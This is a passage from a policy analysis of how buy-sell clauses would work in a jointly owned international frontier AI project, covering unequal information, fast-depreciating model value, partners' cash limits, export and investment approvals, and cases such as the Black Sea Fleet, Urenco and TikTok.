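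The host might not be the only well-informed partner. In *Interview with Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Mahler (2013) asked how a judge can tell which owner is better informed if both are active managers. A joint AI project could have a similar difficulty. The host would know the model best, but another member's intelligence service might know how close a rival state was to matching it, which matters just as much for the price. Landeo and Spier cite a result by the economist John Morgan that the standard clause favours the chooser when each partner holds part of the information. An arbitrator can restore fairness by having one partner name a price and tossing a coin to decide who buys, but then chance again determines who gets the model.

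### What the host state would know

Developers who work with a model every day know which abilities nobody has tested properly, which faults they have patched over, and how the next training run is going. Little of this appears in documents that a partner state could inspect.

Even outsiders with unusual access see only part of what a laboratory knows, and can publish less. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, spent time inside Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing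 about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Buyers at opposite ends of that range would name very different prices for the same laboratory.

Public test scores don't close the gap between what the partners know. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Real work is messier than a test, so the two measures needn't agree, but the comparison shows how far apart two honest valuations could be if one state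 had the test scores and the other had the usage records.

A frontier model's abilities are also hard to value in money. A valuer can at least estimate the revenue from a commercial model, but states would want a frontier model largely for other reasons, such as military planning, cyber defence, or not having to depend on someone else's model. These benefits have no market price. Landeo and Spier are sceptical of outside valuers even for small specialised firms, because valuers know less than the owners and are expensive, and the owners may not agree on whom to appoint. A valuer of a jointly owned model would need secret test results and would then have to decide what military advantage is worth.

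Business law offers uninformed sellers some protection that would work badly here. A contract can include a clawback, which gives the seller more money if the buyer resells at a profit. Partners may also owe each other a duty to disclose. In a New York case from 2002, a buyer resold a company for 250% of the valuation it had given its partner, and the court held that the buyer should have told the partner what the company was worth. But a state that bought a frontier model would most likely keep it. Without a resale, there would be no later price to compare, so the seller might never find out that it had sold too cheaply.

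### A price that goes out of date

Naming a price is even harder because, in frontier AI, the facts behind the price can change within the usual response period of 30 to 60 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by a factor of about 1.2 in 30 days, about 1.5 in 60, and about four in the 225 days that Nadorff and McNeal's model clause can take before anyone submits a price. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would barely affect these factors. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of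 error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Someone naming a price needs to know both how capable the model is and how fast capabilities are changing, and the first is harder to estimate.

A longer horizon doesn't raise a model's value in proportion, and progress elsewhere lowers the value of an existing model because rivals catch up. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, give a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at a little over four months. The lag also varies by ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer one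 for cybersecurity, which states would care about a great deal.

A 60-day response period would use up about two thirds of a jointly owned model's lead if that lead were 93 days, and a little under a third if it were six or seven months. The model's commercial value could fall faster than its lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear in the industry that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leading developers' profit margins. A joint project might be further ahead than any company, though, and a buyer would also get a share in its next model. A good training run during the response period could raise the value just as sharply.

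This uncertainty hurts the proposer even when both partners know the same things. Suppose the whole project is worth 100 to either partner on the day A names a price of 50 for a half. B has 60 days to respond, and by then the project will be worth either 130 or 70, with equal chances, so B waits to see which. If the value has risen, B buys A's half and ends up with 80 (130 less the 50 it paid), while A gets 50. If the value has fallen, B sells for 50 and A is left with 20 (70 less the 50 it paid). On average, B gets 65 and A gets 35. No other price would help A. Any price from 35 to 65 gives it the same average of 35, and any price outside that range gives it less. The response period is in effect a free option for B, and it becomes more valuable the faster the field moves.

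A treaty could reduce the problem by giving the chooser, say, three days to decide whether to buy or sell, and another two months to find the money. That would remove most of the free option, though a chooser who knew less than the proposer would have little time to check the price. Landeo and Spier suggest another partial remedy, a clause requiring the better-informed partner to report events that materially reduce the firm's value. For an AI project, the duty would have to cover good news as well, because a sudden advance in ability, if unreported, would hurt a seller as much as a hidden fault would hurt a buyer.

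### Evening out the knowledge

Shared information seems to help. In Brooks and colleagues' experiment, when the value was high, 51% of pairs remained deadlocked if an uninformed player proposed, compared with 16% if both players knew the value. So the members of a joint project might agree to run the same tests and share the results, or to place their own assessors inside the laboratory.

A buy-sell clause requires only that the partners have comparable knowledge, so two partners who are equally unsure of a model's value can still name a fair price. METR's work at Anthropic offers some hope that an assessor with enough access could end up about as uncertain as the developer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

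Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it could help competitors. The host of a joint project would have the same reason to withhold information from its partners once a buy-out looked likely, since a member that sells its stake may go on to build its own model or join a rival project. The partners would need that information at exactly that time to judge a price. Members could let assessors report to them in private, and the treaty could forbid the host to redact anything, but the host would still have a reason to hold information back.

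Assessors would therefore need access from the start of the project until its end. An assessor who arrived after the deadlock would depend on the host to explain what to test. A host that expected to be the chooser would gain if its partner set the price much too high or much too low, and it could encourage such a mistake by leaving a strong ability untested or a fault unmentioned. Assessors who had worked beside the developers for years would be much harder to mislead, but they would also learn much of the know-how, which gives a host a reason to refuse them.

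Even perfect tests would measure only what the model can do. Japan and the United States could agree on every score and still disagree widely about what sole ownership would be worth, because they face different threats and have different alternatives. Each state would still have to guess how much the other values sole ownership, and the one that didn't have to name the price would have the advantage.

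## When one state can pay and the other cannot

Better tests and permanent assessors would help partners agree on what a model is worth, but a partner also needs the money to buy it. The risk of having to sell at its own price deters a proposer from offering too little only if the chooser can afford to buy. A proposer that knows the chooser can't afford to buy can name a much lower price.

### How a cash limit sets the price

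Suppose A and B each own half of an asset that both know is worth 100 to either of them, but B can raise only 20. A would name a price of 50 if B had plenty of money, but here it names 21. B would net 79 by buying at that price, but it can't raise the money. It has to sell its half, worth 50, for 21, and A nets the 79. A would not name 20, because B could then afford to buy A's half. The price therefore depends on how much B can raise rather than on what the asset is worth.

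In a harsher example from Landeo and Spier, an owner without cash could have to sell half of a $500 million firm for $10 million. New York Business Divorce (2017), a legal blog, quotes Spier's warning that such an owner will "essentially be forced to sell at a deflated price".

A Texas shoot-out gives the same result. If the bids rise in turn, B has to stop at 20 and A wins at 21. If the bids are sealed, B can't honour a bid above 20, so A can win by bidding 21.

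Landeo and Spier suggest that the poorer owner can protect itself by naming the price first. If B names 49, A does better by buying (100 − 49 = 51) than by selling for 49. But A can choose to sell anyway, knowing that B can't pay. Some contracts then cancel B's offer, which leaves A free to name 21. Others let A buy B's half at a discount, say 10%. If the discount applies to the price B named, B gets about 44 instead of 21. A treaty could therefore require the poorer member to propose. But the host of a joint AI project would probably be both the richest and the best-informed member, so the poorer member would have to guess at the price.

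American courts disagree about whether an owner may make a low offer to a partner who lacks cash. Fleischer and Schneider describe a 1976 Texas case in which the court cancelled such a sale, although the buyer had also given its partner inaccurate information about the business. In 1995 a federal court in Minnesota upheld a bid clearly below market value because it followed the contract. In 2007 a New York court upheld a clause despite the owners' unequal wealth, and said it could not add protections that the poorer owner had failed to negotiate. States would be wise to write any such protections into the treaty.

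### Why poorer partners need larger shares

Cramton and colleagues' limits on share sizes, discussed earlier, assume that every owner can pay whatever the procedure requires. *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents* (Pommey, 2020) drops that assumption and examines when owners with limited cash can still separate efficiently.

The procedure has to give each owner a reason to report its valuation honestly. It does this by giving the asset to the owner with the highest valuation and paying each of the others a sum equal to that valuation. With *n* owners, this costs *n* − 1 times the winning valuation, and the procedure has to recover the money by charging the owners. It can't charge an owner more than its cash, or so much that the owner would rather keep its share. An efficient separation is possible exactly when

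the sum over all owners of min(*C*, *l*) ≥ (*n* − 1)*G*

Here *l* is an owner's cash, *C* is the most the procedure can charge that owner before the owner would rather keep its share, and *G* is the average winning valuation. *C* falls as an owner's share grows, because the owner has more to give up.

An owner with little cash can't pay much whatever its share, so up to a point, giving it a larger share doesn't reduce what the procedure can collect from it. The extra share comes from a richer owner, which then has less to give up and will accept a higher charge.

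In one of Pommey's examples, three owners have about $0.66 million, $0.49 million and $0.43 million in cash, and each values the asset at somewhere between zero and $1 million. The procedure needs to collect $1.5 million, but with equal shares it can collect only about $1.47 million. If the richest owner holds 10%, the middle one 40% and the poorest 50%, it can collect about $1.57 million. Giving poorer owners larger shares is no longer reliably better when all the owners have very little cash, because many divisions of the shares then do equally well and perhaps none collects enough.

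Even equal partners need a lot of money. If their valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million, each of *n* partners must have at least $(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) million. That is about $0.33 million each for two partners, $0.6 million for four and $0.8 million for nine. (Pommey's introduction gives $0.8 million for four partners, but the formula and a worked example in the paper give $0.6 million.) These figures assume an auction that Pommey designed to keep the largest payment down. Under the procedure that Cramton and colleagues proposed, two equal partners would need $0.5 million each.

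MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought gives 52% of the equity to the United States, the richest founder, and 15% to the other eight founders together, which is the opposite of what Pommey recommends. Suppose those eight hold equal stakes, only the founders take part, and all nine valuations come from the same range. Under Pommey's condition, the United States would then need cash equal to about 22% of the highest possible value of the project, and each of the other founders would need about 87%. The smaller founders need more because each would have to buy nearly all the equity if it won, whereas the United States already owns most of it.

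It would be hard to avoid giving the richest state the largest share. The draft gives founders equity in proportion to what they invest, and any project that does so will tend to have this result. MacAskill also thinks an American majority is necessary to make the project politically feasible. A treaty that gave New Zealand a larger share than the United States would make a buy-out easier, but the United States would never sign it.

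### What a buy-out would cost

No one knows what a joint project would be worth. For an order of magnitude, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. At that value, each percentage point of equity costs $17.5 billion. If the eight smaller founders hold 1.875% each, the main buy-outs would cost:

| Buyer | What it buys | Equity | Cost |
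|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One smaller founder's stake | 1.875% | $33 billion |
| United States | All eight smaller founders' stakes | 15% | $263 billion |
| Eight smaller founders together | The United States' stake | 52% | $910 billion |
| One smaller founder | The other eight founders' stakes | 65.1% | $1.14 trillion |
| One smaller founder | Everyone else's equity | 98.1% | $1.72 trillion |

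The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, the British public sector $1.7 trillion and New Zealand's central government $90 billion. The United States could buy out New Zealand with less than two days of federal spending. To buy out all its partners, New Zealand would need about 19 years of its central government's spending, and Britain would need about a year of its public sector's spending.

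The unequal stakes would put the smaller founders at a disadvantage even if they had as much money as the United States. To buy out the other side at the same price per point of equity, the eight smaller founders together would have to buy 52 points, and the United States only 15. Suppose the smaller founders could raise $300 billion in time, more than their own stakes are worth. The United States could name a price of just over $5.8 billion a point, about a third of the true value. The smaller founders couldn't afford 52 points at that price, so they would have to sell stakes worth $263 billion for about $87 billion.

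Unlike the owner of a restaurant, a government can raise taxes and borrow for decades, so Germany or Japan could probably finance a very large purchase if it had to. The practical limit is how much its parliament will approve, and how much investors will lend, before the deadline. Other members could estimate that limit fairly well, since governments publish their budgets. Pommey assumes that everyone knows how much cash each owner has, which is more realistic for governments than for most private companies.

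The buyer would also have to pay for future training runs. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and the project is supposed to fund runs larger than companies would pay for. A state that spent everything it could borrow on the equity would have no money left to train a successor to its ageing model.

### How Russia and Ukraine divided a fleet

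States have occasionally bought each other out of a shared military asset. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and Ukraine both claimed its Black Sea Fleet. They had no buy-sell clause and spent more than five years negotiating. Felgenhauer (1999) notes in *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords*, a Princeton case study, that they didn't make a full inventory of the fleet until late in the talks. Estimates of its size ranged from 300 to 635 vessels.

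In July 1992 Russia offered to split the Black Sea Fleet's ships 80–20 in its own favour and then 60–40, and Ukraine refused both. That August Presidents Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine placed the fleet under joint command for three years. In June 1993 they agreed to divide it equally, but the mostly Russian officers came close to mutiny, according to The Independent.

By then Ukraine owed Russia a lot of money for energy. The two presidents met again on 3 September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea. Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian military analyst, writes that the Russian side gave Ukraine an ultimatum to repay the gas debt at once or settle it with a share of the fleet. Russia announced afterwards that Ukraine had agreed to sell its ships and lease out Sevastopol to pay off the debt. Kravchuk said this was only a proposal. *Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet in Russian-Ukrainian Relations*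 (Zaborsky 1995) reports both versions and quotes Kravchuk's explanation for making concessions: "Facing a stronger adversary, one should think how to avoid conflict." Ukraine's defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, opposed any sale and soon resigned, partly over this dispute. He later said the Massandra accords didn't exist, because the presidents had only talked.

The sale didn't go ahead, but Ukraine's finances remained weak. By April 1994 Ukraine owed more than $3.2 billion for oil and gas and had paid nothing towards the fleet's upkeep since December. That month a Russian vessel left Odessa with $10 million worth of equipment, and Ukrainian commandos seized a nearby base in response. Days later Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed that Ukraine would keep the ships it needed and could afford, and sell the rest of its half to Russia. Negotiators decided that Ukraine would keep 164 vessels, or 18.3%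 of the fleet, which left 31.7% to sell. Yeltsin and Ukraine's next president, Leonid Kuchma, adopted the same percentages at Sochi in June 1995.

The two governments signed the final accords on 28 May 1997. According to Felgenhauer, they split the fleet equally on paper, and Russia bought back some of the more modern ships. Russia credited Ukraine with $526 million for part of the fleet and agreed to pay $97.75 million a year to lease the port facilities for 20 years. Those sums, together with a $200 million credit for nuclear weapons Ukraine had given up, went towards Ukraine's debt of about $3 billion. The credit for the ships covered roughly a sixth of that debt. The rent would total almost $2 billion over the lease, so Russia paid Ukraine mostly in debt relief spread over two decades.

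Ukraine did better than it would have under the Russian version of the Massandra deal. It kept part of the fleet, and the accords recognised Crimea and Sevastopol as Ukrainian. It could hold out because it had no deadline for answering Russia's proposal. Under a Russian roulette clause, Russia could have named a low price in September 1993, and Ukraine, which couldn't pay its gas bill, would have had a month or two to buy Russia's share of the fleet at that price or sell its own.

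Ukraine's poverty only partly explains the outcome. Felgenhauer argues that the ships were never the main issue, because Ukraine didn't want a large fleet and was mainly trying to establish its independence and its title to Crimea. Ukraine also controlled the harbour that Russia needed, which gave it some bargaining power. Founders that host data centres might have similar power in a joint AI project. But Russia and Ukraine could wait while old ships rusted, whereas a frontier model could lose most of its lead in a few months.

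The dispute also shows that a richer state may be able to reduce what its partner can pay. In the earlier example, if B owed A 10 and A could demand immediate repayment, B would have only 10 left, and A could name a price of 11, which B could not pay. Russia was Ukraine's creditor and energy supplier as well as its co-owner. A state that supplied its partners' chips, loans or military protection could put similar pressure on them just before naming a price.

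### More time, instalments and lenders

Lawyers have several remedies for a partner that is short of cash. The simplest is to allow more time than the usual 30 to 60 days, which helps a partner that is rich but can't raise money quickly. If B could find 50 within six months, and A had to wait that long for payment, A would have to name a fair price again. More time might help Japan or Germany, where a parliament could approve the borrowing within a year, but not New Zealand, which couldn't raise $1.7 trillion however long it had. Even for a rich partner, the model could be obsolete by the time the buyer paid for it, because at the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows about tenfold in a year.

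Instalments deal with the problem more directly, because the seller in effect lends the buyer the money. If A has to accept 20 now and the rest later, B can buy at 21, so A can no longer name a low price knowing that B cannot buy. A company can often pay the instalments out of its profits, but a state that wanted a model mainly for defence would have to pay out of taxes. Spread over 20 years, the cost of buying everyone else's equity would be about $86 billion a year before interest, nearly as much as New Zealand's central government spends in a year.

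A seller that accepts instalments also has to trust the buyer for years after giving up its stake. Russia was still paying over time under its 20-year lease on Sevastopol when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Treaties could reserve instalments for poorer buyers, so that a small founder would never have to wait for money from a superpower. But the superpower would then have to extend credit to a small state that had just taken over the model. If the model lost its lead, the buyer might decide that it wasn't worth paying the rest.

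B could also borrow from someone else. A bank that knew the asset was worth 100 should be willing to lend B the 21 it needs, and A wouldn't name 21 if it expected this. Landeo and Spier mention a Canadian firm, the Shotgun Fund, that specialises in such loans. Some contracts also let the poorer partner bring in an outside buyer.

This works for a property company because a lender can value the building and seize it if the borrower defaults. A lender to a joint AI project would have to value the model within weeks, probably without seeing the secret test results. It would also struggle to take the model as security, and the other governments might have to approve the lender's involvement. Very few lenders could provide hundreds of billions of dollars, and any that did would probably want a say in how the buyer used the model. The smaller founders might do better to lend to one another, though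 in the example above even $300 billion between them might be too little.

Fleischer and Schneider list two other safeguards. The contract can ban anyone from triggering the clause until the project is well established, but this only postpones the problem. The contract can also require the proposer to give a good-faith estimate of the market value. They find this requirement attractive in theory but hard to apply, and it would be even harder to apply to a model with no market price.

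### Whom the threat frightens

Defenders of these clauses can reply that this objection is beside the point, because owners rarely use the clauses, and the clauses' main value, as Fleischer and Schneider argue, is the pressure to settle.

Landeo and Spier show how a buy-sell clause affects bargaining between equal owners who can both afford a buyout. Suppose the asset is worth 80 while the deadlock lasts and 100 to a sole owner. Without a clause, each owner can refuse to trade and keep a half worth 40, so they might agree on any price from 40 to 60. With a clause, either owner can get 50 by triggering it. Neither will accept less, so 50 is the only price they can agree on, and they can settle quickly.

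If B can raise only 20, the clause still encourages a quick settlement, but on very different terms. A can get 79 by triggering the clause, so it has no reason to offer B more than about 21. Without the clause, B could have refused anything below 40. Unless B names a price first, signing the clause costs it at least 19, even if nobody ever triggers it. This also makes the low rate of use hard to interpret. The clauses may go unused because they encourage fair settlements, or because poorer partners give in before anyone triggers them.

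Germany's Federal Court of Justice has struck down contract terms that let some partners expel another at will, reasoning that a partner under constant threat of expulsion can't exercise its rights freely. Fleischer and Schneider think this "Damocles' Sword" argument could also apply to a buy-sell clause if one partner could never have afforded to buy, because that partner might do almost anything to stop the other from triggering the clause.

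In a joint AI project, this fear would weaken the smaller founders' votes. Under the rules MacAskill summarises, any four founders can block the deployment of a new model. If a blocked decision counted as a deadlock and let the United States name a price, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan would risk losing their stakes cheaply each time they voted no. They might let through a deployment they thought unsafe. The United States could also create a deadlock by proposing something it knew they would refuse. Fleischer and Schneider suggest that a German court might disregard a deadlock that one partner had caused in bad faith, and cite a similar English decision. States would need a tribunal with the power to do the same.

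The threat would be more evenly balanced between two partners of similar wealth, such as Germany and Japan in a project without the United States. But each would also need enough money to buy the other out. If A and B can each raise only 20, neither can use the clause profitably. If A named 20, B would buy A's half at that price, leaving A worse off than under the deadlock. If A named more, B would choose to sell and A couldn't pay. Half of a project worth $1.75 trillion would cost $875 billion, and if neither government could raise close to that, neither would have much reason to fear the clause.

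## Who is allowed to buy

A government that raised $875 billion might still lack permission to spend it on the model. Companies in joint ventures can face a smaller version of this problem. Reed Smith (2019), a law firm, advises partners planning an equal joint venture to check first for limits on foreign ownership, which may apply in countries such as Canada, India, Indonesia, China and Vietnam. Where a foreign company may not own the business alone, it needs a local partner and cannot buy that partner out. Fleischer and Schneider note that a proposer who knows the other partner is barred from buying can exploit this, much as a proposer can exploit a partner's lack of money.

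### A price with no floor

In the last section, B could raise only 20, so A named 21 for a half worth 50. A legal ban on buying is slightly worse for B than having no money, because B couldn't accept A's half even for free. Loans and instalments don't help. A could name zero, or even a negative price like the one in the Valinote case, and B would have to sell. A court might refuse to enforce such a sale, but nothing in the procedure prevents it.

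Often nobody knows beforehand whether permission will come. Suppose B has a probability *q* of getting it, and has to sell at A's price if it fails. If A names a price *p* below 50, B tries to buy. A ends up with *p* if B gets permission and 100 − *p* if it doesn't, so A can expect

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(100 − *p*) = 100(1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*

If *q* is above one half, A's expected payoff grows with *p*, and A does best by naming the fair price of 50. If *q* is below one half, A does best by naming the lowest price it can. With a 40% chance of approval, for example, A can expect 60 by naming zero and only 50 by naming 50. B therefore needs only better than even odds of approval to get a fair price, which is fairly encouraging, provided that A has no influence over the odds.

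### What a buyer would need permission for

If the project's work is secret, the buyer's staff and sites need security clearance. American rules deny clearance to a company under foreign ownership or control unless the owner accepts limits on its role. Under a proxy agreement, one of the strictest arrangements, American citizens with clearance exercise the owner's voting rights, and the owner collects the profits without seeing classified work. Germany could therefore buy an American laboratory under a proxy agreement and never find out what models the laboratory was training.

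Many governments also screen foreign purchases of sensitive businesses. In the United States, a committee chaired by the Treasury, CFIUS, reviews them, and the president can block a sale. Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand get lighter treatment when they buy minority stakes, but CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives them control, and a buy-sell clause is meant to give the buyer control. It is unclear whether screening laws would apply to equity in an organisation created by treaty. They would more clearly apply to the purchase of a contractor or a private data centre.

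Moving the weights abroad may require an export licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and no general rule on weights seems to have replaced it. But the government can still control particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, describes those controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A buyer in late 2026 therefore couldn't look up whether it would need a licence for a given set of weights.

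China is moving towards a written list of controlled AI technologies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 of them, although the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), reports that the draft restricts a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. A jointly owned frontier model would almost certainly meet at least one of these thresholds. The draft also bans the export of models trained on what China classes as its "core data", but exempts technology that is already public. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't make China a founder,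 so China's rules would matter only to a project that included China or used Chinese technology.

Exports of restricted technology need approval from China's commerce ministry, and existing law already covers transfers made through investment, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Until the ministry adopts a final list, exporters must register newly listed technologies before exporting them. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) requires registration when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of listed technology in China, so a sale of equity could count as an export even if the weights stayed on the same computers. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation that installing a restricted model abroad is an export, while letting foreigners use it over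 the internet is not. China's rules would therefore make it easier for a departing member to keep using the model than to buy it.

A buyer also needs chips, and the states that supplied the technology in them may keep some control over them long after delivery. American rules cover many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. None of those countries is a founder in MacAskill's draft, but a project might well build a data centre in one. If the United States then sold its stake, the data centre might need licences it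 had not needed before.

### Sixty days against several months

Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025*, a legal guide, describes the usual window of 30 to 60 days for put and call options in one country where foreign buyers also need official approval before they can take over shares in telecoms, oil services or security companies. Government reviews can easily take longer:

| Review | Time the law allows |
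|---|---|
| Foreign investment, United States | 45 days, then 45 more for an investigation, up to 15 for an extension and 15 for the president to decide |
| Foreign investment, United Kingdom | 30 working days, then up to 75 more, or about 21 weeks in all |
| Export of restricted technology, China | 30 working days before negotiations and 15 after the contract, or about nine weeks |

The delay is longer than these limits suggest, because they run only from the date officials accept an application, and American officials often let the parties withdraw and apply again. The Chinese procedure also conflicts with a Russian roulette clause, which begins with an irrevocable price, because an exporter needs the ministry's preliminary consent before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer.

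A government review can delay a sale for months or stop it. Rong recounts that Meta agreed in December 2025 to pay $2 billion to $2.5 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore that summer. Chinese officials began an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Even allies can be slow to approve a sale of something far less sensitive than a frontier model. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump let it close that June, after Nippon Steel gave the American government a special share with veto rights.

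Governments can also act quickly. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that by 22 October, six days after China announced the new requirement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. But Beijing wanted its companies to keep expanding abroad, and a transfer that would give a rival state sole control of a model would presumably take longer.

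Business buyers handle slow reviews by signing first and closing once the approvals arrive. A treaty could allow the same, with B choosing to buy within a few days and the sale closing months later. The price would then be fixed while the model aged, and the seller would have little reason to maintain the model. B might also regain the free option that a short response period was meant to remove, because if the model lost value during the review, B's government could fail to supply the documents needed for approval.

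### When a co-owner issues the licence

If the United States named a low price for the equity and the eight smaller founders unexpectedly raised the money and chose to buy, they would then need American licences and security clearances, and perhaps CFIUS approval. The president who directs the American vote in the project would also make the final decision in the investment review, and American law exempts that decision from review by the courts. In the formula above, A's government would be choosing *q*, so it could set *q* at zero and name a price close to zero.

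The United States could refuse a foreign buyer in good faith if its officials believed that the buyer would let the weights leak. A sincere refusal and a self-serving one would look much the same to outsiders, especially if the reasons were secret.

The June 2026 order shows how little warning a government needs to give. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and didn't give specific details of the government's security concern. It covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and to comply the company had to switch off both models for every customer. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Eighteen days is short for a customer, but a similar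 order on the last day of a response period could decide who owned a joint project.

Smaller founders could also block some purchases. MacAskill's draft puts half the compute outside the United States, so Japan could block an American purchase of data centres in Japan. That would protect Japan from losing them at a low price. But if each side's government could stop the other side from buying, the clause would produce a sale only when both governments wanted one, and they could agree to that sale without the clause.

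### Urenco's owners and their governments

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, shows how states can separate ownership from permission. Its centrifuges make fuel for power stations, but the same technology can make material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop it together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest. Under the treaty, a joint committee oversees security, safeguards and transfers of the technology. Each of the three governments has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so the German government has a veto even though it owns no shares.

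In April 2013 the British government announced it planned to sell some or all of its stake in Urenco, provided the sale protected its security and non-proliferation interests. E.ON and RWE wanted to sell too, as Germany was closing its nuclear power stations. The Dutch finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, told parliament that year that the Netherlands was also prepared to sell if it could protect the public interest in other ways. Press estimates valued the company at up to €10 billion.

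The plan stalled even though all the owners were willing to sell. The three governments had to agree on who could buy and on how they would control the technology once private investors owned the company, and many Dutch members of parliament were wary of selling at all. Japan had also shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which reduced demand for enrichment and the price the owners could expect. It is hard to separate the effect of needing the governments' permission from that of the lower price. More than a decade after the British announcement, the same shareholders each still held a third.

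An earlier sale did succeed. In November 2003 the French nuclear company Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, which makes Urenco's centrifuges. France already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment plant, so Areva was about as safe a buyer as the three governments could have found. The deal still needed approval under European competition law and a new treaty with France, which the four states signed at Cardiff in July 2005. It closed in July 2006, more than two and a half years after the agreement, and Areva could use the centrifuges but was not allowed to learn their design.

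These were voluntary sales to outsiders, and a sale from one existing owner to another might have gone more smoothly. Urenco could keep enriching uranium during the sale process, and its equipment lasts for decades. If a joint AI project spent two and a half years on a sale, its model would probably be obsolete by the end.

### TikTok and the algorithm that stayed behind

The US government forced the sale of TikTok's American business, but the Chinese government controlled what its owner could sell. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the short-video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business within 90 days. Two weeks later China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to sell the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees, which was widely considered the most valuable part of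 the app. The sale Trump had ordered didn't happen.

Congress tried again in April 2024 with a law that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the business or face a ban. The law also prohibited TikTok, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance to operate the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, who returned to office three days later, repeatedly postponed enforcement. By early April 2025, negotiators had nearly finished a deal to move the business into a new company with mostly American owners. Then Trump announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods. According to the Associated Press, ByteDance's representatives told the White House that China would not approve the deal until the two governments had negotiated over trade.

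Talks in Madrid that September produced a framework, and a Chinese official said afterwards that it included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, 21 months after Congress passed the law.

The buyers got most of a new joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15%. Other investors took about 35%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture is responsible for American users' data and content moderation. It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. ByteDance also kept the American advertising and online shopping businesses.

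Vice President JD Vance had valued the American business at $14 billion, far below many analysts' estimates. ByteDance faced a ban and could sell only to buyers that Washington accepted, so the argument about barred partners would imply a low price. But the buyers also received much less than the whole business, so the price doesn't show how large any discount was.

A joint AI project could end in a similar compromise. A state that buys out its partners might get their equity and data centres but only a licence to use the weights, on terms that a former partner could later tighten.

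### Clearing every member in advance

The founders could try to settle all of this while they were still on good terms. The treaty could name every member as an eligible buyer, exempt sales between members from investment screening, and grant standing export licences for the weights and chips. Each member could also keep enough security-cleared staff and sites to run the model.

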